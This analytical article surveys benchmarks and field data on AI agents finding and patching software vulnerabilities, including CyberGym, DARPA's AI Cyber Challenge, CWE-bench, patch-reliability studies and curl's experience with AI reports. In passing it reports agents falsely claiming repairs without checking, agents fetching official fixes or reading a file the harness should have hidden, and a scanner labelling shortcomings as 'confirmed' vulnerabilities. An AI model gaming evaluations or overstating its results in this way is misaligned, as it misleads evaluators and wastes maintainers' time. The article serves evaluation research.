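The agent gets the description, the old source code and a compiled copy of the program. It submits an input, sees what the program did, and can revise the input and try again. The scorer runs each input on both versions:

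| Old version | Repaired version | Likely meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Runs normally | The input triggers the described flaw | Pass |
| Crashes | Crashes | It triggers another flaw, or the fix is incomplete | Fail |
| Runs normally | Crashes | It triggers a flaw that only the repaired version shows | Fail |
| Runs normally | Runs normally | It triggers nothing | Fail |

Running the repaired version shows whether the crash comes from one particular flaw. Without this check, an agent could pass by finding any bug in the project, and the typical project has about 387,000 lines of code.

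### Scores since 2025, and flaws nobody knew about

CyberGym was hard for the models of 2025. The first version of *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 11.9%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later version reports 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and, on a random sample of 300 tasks, 22.0% for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 7.7%.

Those scores are now out of date. AI companies report CyberGym results when they release models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the increase may come from better harnesses and larger budgets, as it did when Naptime raised the scores on CyberSecEval 2.

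The standard task also leaves out much of a security researcher's work, because the description tells the agent roughly where to look and what is wrong. Wang and colleagues measured how much such information helps by giving GPT-4.1 more or less of it:

| Given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Old code only | 3.5% |
| Old code and description (the standard task) | 9.4% |
| The same, plus the place where the program crashed | 13.1% |
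| The same, plus the fix and the repaired code | 17.1% |

The first row may understate what the agent could do, because the agent had no description of which of a project's flaws it was supposed to find.

In 759 cases, an input failed the test because it crashed the repaired version of the software, and 35 of these inputs also crashed the latest version. After removing duplicates and checking the causes by hand, the researchers found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. They also found 18 old fixes that were incomplete.

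They then ran two models on the current versions of 431 projects, with no description and no target. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes from 7 new vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 caused 56 crashes from 22. Four vulnerabilities were on both lists, so this experiment found 25, which brought the total from both experiments to 34. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CyberGym scores predict real ability, since GPT-5 also did better on the benchmark. Two models are too few to establish that, but the result shows that models scoring around 10–20% could already find new flaws in heavily fuzzed software.

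### CyberGym-E2E takes away the description

In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), Shi, Rheem and colleagues test the whole job, from finding a flaw to repairing it. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, again from OSS-Fuzz. The agent gets the code and a working build environment, but no description. It has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and patch the code. The scorer then checks four things in order:

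1. The agent's input crashes the original program.
2. The agent's patch stops that crash.
3. The project's existing tests still pass.
4. The patch also stops the crash from the input that OSS-Fuzz saved.

An agent succeeds if it passes the first three checks. The fourth shows whether it repaired the flaw the benchmark's builders intended. In a separate test of repair alone, the agent gets the saved input and the crash report at the start.

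| Model | Repair only | Input causes a crash | Patch stops it and tests pass | Intended flaw repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The three models are about equally good at repair, so most of the difference between them comes from how often they find a flaw. All runs had a limit of 90 minutes, and all but those in the last row had a limit of $10 per task. The cost limit accounts for much of the difference, because Opus 4.6 costs more per word than the others. Without that limit, its success rate rose from 38% to 63%.

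GPT-5.4 repaired the intended flaw in only about a third of the tasks it passed. In the rest, it had usually found a different flaw or another symptom of the same mistake. Shi and colleagues count these as successes, which is reasonable because a maintainer would want to know about any real flaw. But an agent can pass by finding the easiest flaw in a project, so the 65.9% pass rate doesn't measure recall. The 22.2% is closer to the chance that the agent finds and repairs a particular flaw.

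CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E also checked for contamination by comparing each model's scores on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff. Most models did about equally well on the two groups. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6% on CyberGym, and GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0% on CyberGym-E2E. Neither drop was statistically significant, but there were so few later flaws that the comparisons could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

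### Which flaws can become tasks

Sanitizers limit these benchmarks mostly to memory errors. A website that forgets to check who is asking for a file can let an attacker read other people's data without anything crashing. Wang and colleagues defend their focus by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, in which memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. This argument is good for browsers and operating systems but weak for web applications.

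A crash also doesn't show how serious a flaw is. In the first version of CyberGym, 30% of the tasks involved reading past the end of a block of memory. The cookie flaw in curl was of this kind, and the maintainers rated it Low.

A fuzzer had already triggered every flaw in CyberGym through an entry point written for fuzzing, so the collection is less likely to include flaws that need an unusual command-line option or a long series of steps. Many of the saved inputs that trigger the flaws are also very short. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55% of the tasks with inputs under 10 bytes, but at most 15% in any input-length group of 100 bytes or more.

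Old software must also still build, which removes many candidates. Shi and colleagues dropped about half of their candidates because the commit message was vague or covered unrelated changes, leaving about 1,400. They dropped about 200 more because they couldn't find the vulnerable commit or the saved input didn't behave as expected, and then about 400 more, mainly because an agent couldn't compile the project or find its tests. Human reviewers rejected about a quarter of the rest, leaving 615 tasks in the first version of the benchmark. The surviving projects have clear commit messages and good tests, which may well make them easier for agents to work on.

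OSS-Fuzz saves an input that triggers each flaw it finds. Such proofs are scarce elsewhere, and 78.9% of CVEs have no public proof of concept. VulnRepairEval, a benchmark that tests patches by running exploits against them, started with 448 candidate CVEs and ended up with 23 usable cases, or about 5%. Mined datasets have thousands of CVEs because each entry requires only a fix commit.

Benchmarks that run the software mostly don't count false alarms. On CyberGym, an agent can submit many useless inputs and still get full credit if one works. Shi and colleagues saw agents claim, without checking, that they had repaired a flaw. Their benchmark scores a false claim zero, the same as an admission of failure, but a maintainer would have to spend time finding out that the claim was wrong.

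### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge penalised wrong answers. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the contest using the systems' code, the organisers' database and interviews with the teams.

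The 48 scored challenges came from 24 real C and Java projects, including curl, Wireshark and medical imaging software. They contained 63 known vulnerabilities. Experts wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that no system could have memorised them. A few were real flaws that were discovered while the organisers prepared the challenges. The vulnerabilities covered 34 CWE types, including path traversal and command injection as well as memory errors.

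In 16 challenges, a system had to search the whole project, as a team might before a release. In the other 32, it had to examine one proposed change. Systems earned points for four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that repairs a flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a static analyser's report is true | 0.5 to 1 |
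| Grouping of all submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers based these values on how much work each submission would save a developer, or cause if it was wrong. A late submission earned as little as half the points of an immediate one. The deduction for inaccuracy was mild. A system with 50% of its submissions on a challenge right lost 6% of its points for that challenge, and one with 40% right lost 13%. A maintainer who had to read the other 60% would probably judge the system more harshly.

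After the final, DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 of the 70 planted flaws it counted, and patched 43 of them. Zhang, Park and colleagues list slightly fewer scored challenges, 63. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These finds are more convincing because no organiser had made sure that the flaws could be found.

The contest used large, real projects, such as Wireshark with 4.9 million lines, and each challenge started with an ordinary event such as a new release or a proposed change. The flaws were less realistic because they were planted. Proposed changes with a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from 3,200 lines to over a million, so a system could have guessed from length alone whether a change contained a planted flaw. Nothing in the analysis suggests that any team did this.

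The organisers also corrected a scoring problem after the semifinal. In that round, a system got credit for a patch only if it had also written an input that triggered the flaw. This penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the scorer tested every patch against the inputs from all seven teams, which is a harder test than a single input.

### Tasks taken from security work

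*BountyBench* (2025) builds its tasks from bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay to people who report vulnerabilities. It has 40 bounties from 25 systems, covering nine of the ten risk categories in OWASP's widely used list. Agents have to detect, exploit or patch a flaw, and the bounty gives each task a value in dollars. The benchmark varies how much information agents get about the flaw, and they do better with more. Unlike a crash, a bounty is good evidence that somebody cared about the flaw. But the builders prepared every task by hand, and with only 40 tasks, one success changes a score by 2.5 percentage points.

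*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests a defender's work more broadly. Each of its 250 tasks is a real repository with new flaws added. The tasks cover eight languages and 185 CWE types, including weak login systems and poor cryptography. The agent reads a description of the system and its potential attackers, but isn't told the type, location or number of flaws. It passes if its patch blocks the benchmark's attacks and the software still works. Agents scored about the same on the 150 private tasks as on the public ones.

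| Agent | Average success per attempt | Solved in at least one of four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The third column is less useful to a defender than it looks, because a defender who doesn't know the flaw can't run the benchmark's hidden attacks to choose between an agent's four patches. Attempts to trigger a flaw are easier to check, since anyone can run the four inputs and see which one works. For repairs, a more cautious figure is the share of tasks that an agent solved every time, which was 53% for Opus 5.5 and 55% for GPT-6 Astra.

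Opus 5.5 led clearly in three of the ten classes of weakness and GPT-6 Astra in another three, so a benchmark limited to memory errors could rank the agents differently. CWE-bench has its own bias because every repository contains a flaw. An agent that always assumes something is wrong is therefore always right, and it isn't penalized for changing sound code as long as the tests pass.

Developers can also use AI earlier, to review a change before they merge it into the main code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 cases from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of them use the actual change that introduced a vulnerability, while most earlier tests of this kind worked backwards from the fix. To confirm they had the right change, the researchers usually ran the same input on three versions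 of the code. The flaw had to be absent before the change, present after it and gone after the fix.

The agents answer in words, which can't be scored by running a program, so a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether each agent had explained the actual cause. Eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6 scored highest but was statistically tied with GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 therefore judged its own answers as well as those of other models, though a second judge, Sonnet 4.6, agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on reports that contained any findings.

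In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. One case was a nine-line change to curl that introduced a use-after-free. All eight models reported something in that file, but four described a memory leak and the GPT models described an ordinary logic error. A benchmark that checked only the file would have counted all eight as correct. A maintainer who looked there might still have found the real problem, so the strict score probably understates how useful the reports were.

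Products designed for security review did not consistently find more flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer than the same model in OpenAI's general coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness found 7.7 points more than Opus 5.5 alone on the tasks it completed, but at about ten times the typical cost and with more findings to read. Yang and colleagues did not measure precision, so it is unclear whether Codex Security was worse or only more cautious. A team that gets too many false alarms might prefer Codex Security.

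### Patches that stop the proof and leave the cause

A patch can stop a crash without removing the flaw behind it. Suppose one function miscalculates a record's length, and three others use that length to copy data. The supplied proof of concept crashes the first of the three. A patch that adds a check in that function will stop the crash, but the other two can still overrun their buffers. Shi and colleagues found a few such patches among those that passed all their checks.

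A patch can also stop the crash by breaking something else. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP, whose `range` function makes a list running from one value to another. A faulty check sometimes treated other kinds of value as text, which could crash the program. PHP's developers corrected the check. Another possible patch rejects the call unless both values are text. It stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests, but it also rejects a mixture of numbers and text that PHP is meant to accept. Only a test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

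Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects whose developers had added or changed a test as part of the fix. They then ran three Claude models in the same harness:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the older tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

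About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the new tests. The older tests rejected few patches, as in CyberGym-E2E, so a benchmark that relies on them can miss many bad patches.

In Le and colleagues' figures, success on the developers' tests rose by 17 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, while success at stopping crashes rose by 12.5. These figures don't support their statement that success on the tests improved much more slowly. The gap between the two success rates is still large, but it is smaller for Opus 4.7 than for either older model.

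The developers' tests can also be too strict. They may enforce a project's conventions or design choices as well as its security, and an agent cannot be sure what those conventions and choices are. A patch that fails the tests may still be safe, so the true share of good repairs by Opus 4.7 is probably between 61% and 90%.

The set-up affected scores too. Instructions on how to build and test the software raised Sonnet 4.0's success rate at stopping crashes from 72% to 92% on the 25 C and C++ bugs, but made little difference for the other languages. On the Go bugs, showing the agent the proof as readable source code raised that rate from 69% to 95%. Neither change raised the pass rate on the developers' tests nearly as much.

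Some agents found the answer instead of working it out. One searched the web and opened the official fix, another found an earlier version of the fix in the project's history, and a third read a file that the harness should have hidden. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, notes that a human developer would also search the history. But when an agent finds an existing answer, its score doesn't measure whether it can repair a new flaw.

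*PatchBench* (2026) responded to similar doubts. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 97.3% of the 300 repair tasks in SEC-bench, an older benchmark. Those tasks used public flaws with published fixes, and a patch had to stop only one supplied input. PatchBench puts flaws into other real code to make memory less useful, and it tests patches more thoroughly. The best agent solved 59% of its 213 tasks, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for developers. The flaws, the code and the tests all changed, so the fall from 97% to 59% can't show how much of the old score came from memory and how much from weak checking.

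### The dispute over 1Password's study

The lowest figures come from the password-manager company 1Password. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,480 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recent vulnerabilities. After excluding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix, the company found that:

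- 26.0% repaired the flaw without causing other problems
- 20.1% repaired it but wrongly changed how the software behaved
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both

For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet deliberately chose hard cases. Each official fix had to involve several files, functions or paths through the code. The two models also graded the patches, and the published figures average their verdicts.

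The security company Trail of Bits responded in September with a post titled "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". According to Wheeler's summary, the company found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and that the study used only default reasoning settings. It also calculated that 2,634 of the 3,067 patches it counted (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits said this figure overstated the models' success, since blocking one exploit is not a full repair.

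The 86% and the 26% measure different things, much like Le and colleagues' 90% and 61%. The criticism of the prompts is fair, but 1Password's results suggest that bad advice was not the main problem, since the share of clean repairs was only 31% even with correct guidance, compared with 15% with wrong guidance. The criticisms of the ban on testing and the default settings are harder to dismiss, because an agent that can't run the software can't check its patch. 1Password replied that it had wanted to model the constraints developers plausibly work under, and accepted that its choices may have limited the results.

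Both sides had some stake in the dispute. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a project to patch open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticised two of that project's patches. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, says in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) that the paper's authors used to work there too. She found arithmetic errors in the paper and objected to its claim that very little earlier work existed on the subject.

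A more basic limit is that the thousands of patches cover only six vulnerabilities, and success varied widely between them. Writing more patches for the same six makes their average more precise, but another six could have given a very different result.

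## What maintainers and security teams reported in 2025 and 2026

An agent can pass an executable benchmark with a crash that the program's maintainers would not call a vulnerability. The best evidence of how often findings are valid in practice comes from maintainers, bug-bounty programs and AI companies that publish the outcomes of their reports. Their confirmation rates range from about 5% to 97%. Much of the variation comes from who judged the findings and what they counted as valid.

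### Five sets of findings in curl

curl has one of the most detailed public records. Anyone can send the project a report, and only about 5% of the reports it received in 2025 proved valid, according to figures from Stenberg cited by Lbath and colleagues. Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours. At a 5% confirmation rate, the team would spend roughly 30 to 240 working hours for every vulnerability it confirmed.

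The curl project ended its bug bounty because of low-quality AI-generated reports. By April 2026 the share of confirmed reports had risen to 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In an informal poll Stenberg ran on Mastodon, people from dozens of other projects, including Firefox and Django, described the same trend.

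Better reports gave curl's maintainers more work. Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg saying that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. If the number of reports doubles and the confirmed share triples, the team has about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, about as many as in the five years covered by Stenberg's 2025 account of triage.

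Several companies have also scanned curl with their own tools:

| Findings | Number | Vulnerabilities | Plain bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports, 2025 | Not given | About 5% | Not given | Not given |
| ZeroPath and Aisle, 2025 | 809 | About 15%, including bugs | Counted at left | About 85% |
| Public reports, 2026 | Hundreds | 15–16% | About 43% | About 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
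| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The figures for ZeroPath and Aisle, two AI tools, come from Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. He counted every confirmed problem the team fixed, whether or not it affected security.

Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) explains that somebody with access used it to scan 178,000 lines of curl and sent him the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, at Low severity. Three others were shortcomings that the documentation already mentioned, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, nearly all of them real.

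Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools, which had led to more fixes in curl. But those tools had scanned the code first, when it had more bugs and some were easier to find, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is best.

The November scan was larger. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated Medium and the rest Low. The curl team confirmed five, all Low. One report was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw the report described.

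Of OSS Scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem, compared with about 58% of the public reports of 2026. Only 11% of its findings were vulnerabilities, compared with 15–16% of the public reports. Stenberg thought its reports were of high quality but labelled problems as vulnerabilities far too often.

curl's own standards had also changed. The team now rejects more unlikely problems that it would once have rated Low, so some of the 36 plain bugs might have been confirmed as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

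### Who decides that a finding is valid

Higher confirmation rates come from single systems or senders, and the people judging the findings are often not the maintainers:

| Findings | Number judged | Share valid | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, June 2025 | 886 | 72% | Programs on HackerOne |
| Mythos Preview, rated High or Critical, May 2026 | 1,752 | 90.6% | Security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
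| All Claude models, November 2026 | 6,376 | 94.2% | Security firms |
| Reports to wolfSSL, October 2026 | Not given | 97% | wolfSSL |

XBOW is a commercial AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities autonomously. The company published the 72% figure itself, but the verdicts came from the organisations that received its reports. They had little reason to be generous, because they had to deal with the false reports. The figure covers only the reports they had closed. Of the 1,060 reports XBOW had sent, the recipients had fixed 130 by then.

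The Mythos Preview figure comes from Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, its program for giving organisations early access to the model. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them High or Critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid and agreed that 1,094 (62%) were High or Critical. The 90.6% therefore does not directly measure the accuracy of the other 17,000 or so findings, which the model had rated less serious.

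Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public dashboard of the whole process. On 2 November it showed:

- 37,966 candidates
- 6,376 reviewed by outside firms
- 6,009 judged valid
- 5,087 reported to maintainers, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly
- 629 fixed

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Because Anthropic gives priority to serious findings, the firms' results may not hold for the rest. Anthropic warns that the reports it sent directly may contain false positives, though some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

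A "valid" finding on the dashboard also differs from a vulnerability that curl would accept. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the true-positive rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. A firm can reproduce a fault but can't know whether the maintainers will consider it a security problem. The firms' test is close to the one that 41 of curl's 45 findings passed. The findings behind the firms' 94% and curl's 11% could therefore be of similar quality, although a single project is weak evidence for this.

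Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust data it would not release. The dashboard partly addresses the second complaint by publishing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Once the details become public, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered them, but the hash can't show that the finding was valid.

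The 97% for wolfSSL, a cryptography library, is harder to assess. Lbath and colleagues take it from a post by the company and do not give the number of reports, so it could mean 29 out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000. In an earlier account of its work with Anthropic, wolfSSL reported that findings from Mythos Preview had led to eight CVEs. A high rate is plausible for this kind of software, because if a cryptography library accepts a forged signature, its maintainers can hardly classify that as documented behaviour or an ordinary bug.

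### From raw output to usable reports

A confirmation rate usually leaves out findings that someone discarded before reporting the rest. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) report that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, no more than one raw finding in 20 became a report. The rest weren't necessarily false, since screening can also remove duplicates and trivial bugs.

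The security company Theori filters findings by severity. Leano (2026), in *Xint's False Positive Rate*, writes that the company's product, Xint, scanned 600,000 lines of OpenSSL and flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities, 17 of which it rated critical. A researcher tried to trigger those 17 and succeeded with 14, so the company reports a false-positive rate of 18%. That rate covers only the top 4% of the findings, because nobody tested the other 394. Leano acknowledges that the untested findings could have a different error rate, but argues that security teams would look at the most severe findings first anyway.

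Another vendor, Echo, compared three models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3. All three searched the same versions of three widely used projects with the same harness, according to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. They produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, unreachable faults and documented behaviour, which left 121 distinct issues:

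- One model found 100 of them.
- Two models found 20.
- All three found one.

This overlap gives a rough idea of how much each model missed, which field evidence rarely does. The three models made 143 detections of the 121 issues (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), or about 48 per model. If all 121 are real, the average model found about 39% of the real issues in this code, or less if all three models missed some.

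Echo concluded that different models lead attackers and defenders to different flaws. That may be true, but chance could explain much of the difference. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that when Contrast Security, another vendor, ran a single AI scanner three times on identical code, only 17% of its findings recurred. If one scanner's findings vary that much between runs, two different models would often find different flaws even if they had the same strengths.

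Contrast also reported that scanning a codebase of two million lines cost about $315 in model fees, while triaging the results cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much. Contrast and Echo both sell security products, so they benefit if customers believe that scanning alone isn't enough. Even so, curl's experience is consistent with triage costing more than scanning.

### Why maintainers reject findings

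VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists triage questions for maintainers that largely match curl's grounds for rejecting a report. A benchmark's label covers few of them:

| Reason for rejection | Example | Nearest equivalent in a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | One of OSS Scanner's 45 findings | The label "not vulnerable" |
| It is a plain bug | 36 of the same 45 | Usually none, and a crash often counts as success |
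| The behaviour is documented | Three of Mythos Preview's five findings in curl | None |
| Nobody could reach it in practice | Some of the findings that Echo removed | Partly covered when the scorer runs the whole program |
| Somebody has already reported it | Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger | The AI Cyber Challenge's points for grouping submissions |
| It is outside the project's security boundary | Some of Anthropic's "won't fix" findings | None |

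Most of these reasons depend on information outside the code. The same finding can be a valuable discovery or a duplicate depending on when it is reported, even if the software hasn't changed. A benchmark label attached to a function can't reflect this difference. In November Anthropic had to lower its count of reported findings, mainly because many were duplicates of its own earlier ones.

Reports that mistake documented behaviour for a flaw are a different problem, because checking the project's manual would rule them out. A detector that is given only a function can't check the manual, while an agent with access to the whole repository can, but the scan of curl with Mythos Preview still produced three such reports.

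Mined datasets contain very few examples of code that looks suspicious but turns out to be acceptable. If the curl team rejects a report and changes nothing, there is no fix commit for a script to collect. The safe samples are therefore mostly repaired functions or ordinary code that nobody had reason to suspect. Maintainers spend much of their time on the suspicious but acceptable code, yet a detector can score well without having to recognise it.

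Even when everyone accepts that a flaw is real, they may disagree about its severity. In Echo's study, the models rated 45% of the issues High or Critical, and only 26% kept that rating after validation. GLM-5.3 rated one issue Critical, Mythos 5.1 rated it High and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it Low after testing. Yes-or-no scoring would give the first two answers equal credit and the third none, although the third may have been closest to a maintainer's view.

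### What practitioners ask for

Stenberg's main complaint about recent reports is their length. Nearly all of them now run to hundreds of lines, whatever the size of the problem, and they are often repetitive. He wants a person to explain the problem briefly at the top. He is happier with the proofs of vulnerability, which used to take reporters a lot of effort and now usually come with the report. Proposed patches are less reliable. Some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix.

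He also wants fewer reports of faults that depend on the improbable option combinations AI models generate. Fixing such a fault as a vulnerability requires a CVE and an advisory and creates work for everyone who distributes curl, but has almost no benefit for users. The project can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because someone else could appeal and get a CVE for them.

Wolf and Cochran argue in their title for fixes over reports. Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who use AI to find flaws send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, and publish how many targets and reports their results come from. Leano, by contrast, argues that security teams need to know about the flaws an attacker would use and can tolerate some false alarms.

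All of these are individual opinions, and several come from companies with something to sell. Lbath and colleagues collected 503 public statements about the effects of AI on vulnerability research and the defences against it. The sample is broad, but it leaves out maintainers who never write about their work, so it can't show how many maintainers would prefer fewer false alarms to fewer missed flaws. Someone choosing between two detectors would need to know that.

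### The wider record

The review by Lbath and colleagues, from NIST, the University of Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, is the broadest attempt to compare such results. They count performance on planted flaws, even realistic ones that organisers put into real projects for the AI Cyber Challenge, only as complementary evidence. A system reaches a level on the review's main scale only through results on real software, and small samples need other supporting evidence.

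By this standard, agents could find and prove vulnerabilities without human help by mid-2025. Their precision reached that of human experts in August 2025, when an agentic system for Android apps had 97% of its reported flaws confirmed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, also reached that level in October 2026. When it ran in a published harness, 94.5% of its reports on a production codebase were correct.

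The review counts a finding as correct if the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer accepts it. This makes it possible to compare many sources, but it can hide how much the result depends on who judged the findings and by what standard. In the curl results, the same 45 OSS Scanner findings could count as expert work or as mostly wrong.

The paper also analysed more than 300,000 CVE records. Organisations published 89,749 from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number that named an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That is under 3% of the records published in those ten months, but most records name no tool, so AI's true share could be much larger.

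The share of flaws rated High or Critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. AI systems may have contributed to the rise, but the share was about the same in records that credit them as in other records from the same organisations. In software where the age of bugs is known, severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, but outside the Linux kernel the age is known for only 2–3% of records.

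The time to fix a flaw hardly changed. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, the yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's median time to fix a flaw was 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI finder, shorter than for its other external reports.

These medians cover only flaws that somebody fixed. The share that get fixed at all varies a great deal:

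| Program | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Project Zero's reports and the OSS-Fuzz results predate the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. Large batches of reports had low fix rates then too. Between 2019 and 2023, 26% of the reports from an automated system that fuzzes the Linux kernel were fixed within 90 days.

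In the two Anthropic rows, reports that had outside review were five times as likely to lead to a fix. This doesn't prove that the review made the difference, because the groups also differ in severity, age and target, and Lbath and colleagues caution against this kind of conclusion. A report sent last week has had little chance to be fixed, so the fix rate is a poor measure of precision. It does show how much of a system's output has made software safer so far.

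### How the flaws differ from those in benchmarks

The mix of weaknesses depends heavily on the project. Stenberg calculates that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026, or 17%. Mythos Preview found no memory errors in curl. Years of fuzzing and protective coding have removed most of the easy-to-find memory errors.

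Memory errors are much more common in the software that Anthropic scanned. Of the 95 public CVE records on its dashboard in early November, 65 were for out-of-bounds reads or writes or use-after-free errors. wolfSSL was an exception. Seven of its 13 records involved mistakes in cryptography or in checking certificates and signatures, including one that let an attacker forge certificates. Neither CyberGym, which relies on sanitizers, nor LAVA can cover flaws like these.

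Severity is harder to compare. Over 90% of the reports that curl received in recent years were quickly judged to be below High, and Stenberg rated only one of the 22 vulnerabilities fixed in the October release as High. More than half of all CVE records in the same period were High or Critical. Part of this difference comes from using different scales. For example, curl's cookie flaw was Low on the project's own scale but High on CVSS. Most benchmarks give every flaw the same weight, regardless of severity.

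Vulnerable functions may be more common in curl than one would expect. The project had about 176,000 lines of C code in May, so the 81 vulnerabilities come to roughly one per 2,200 lines. If its functions averaged 40 lines and each flaw were in a different one, about one function in 54 would have been vulnerable, which is closer to PrimeVul's one in 34 than to Real-Vul's one in 824. The 40-line average is an assumption, but undiscovered flaws would raise the rate.

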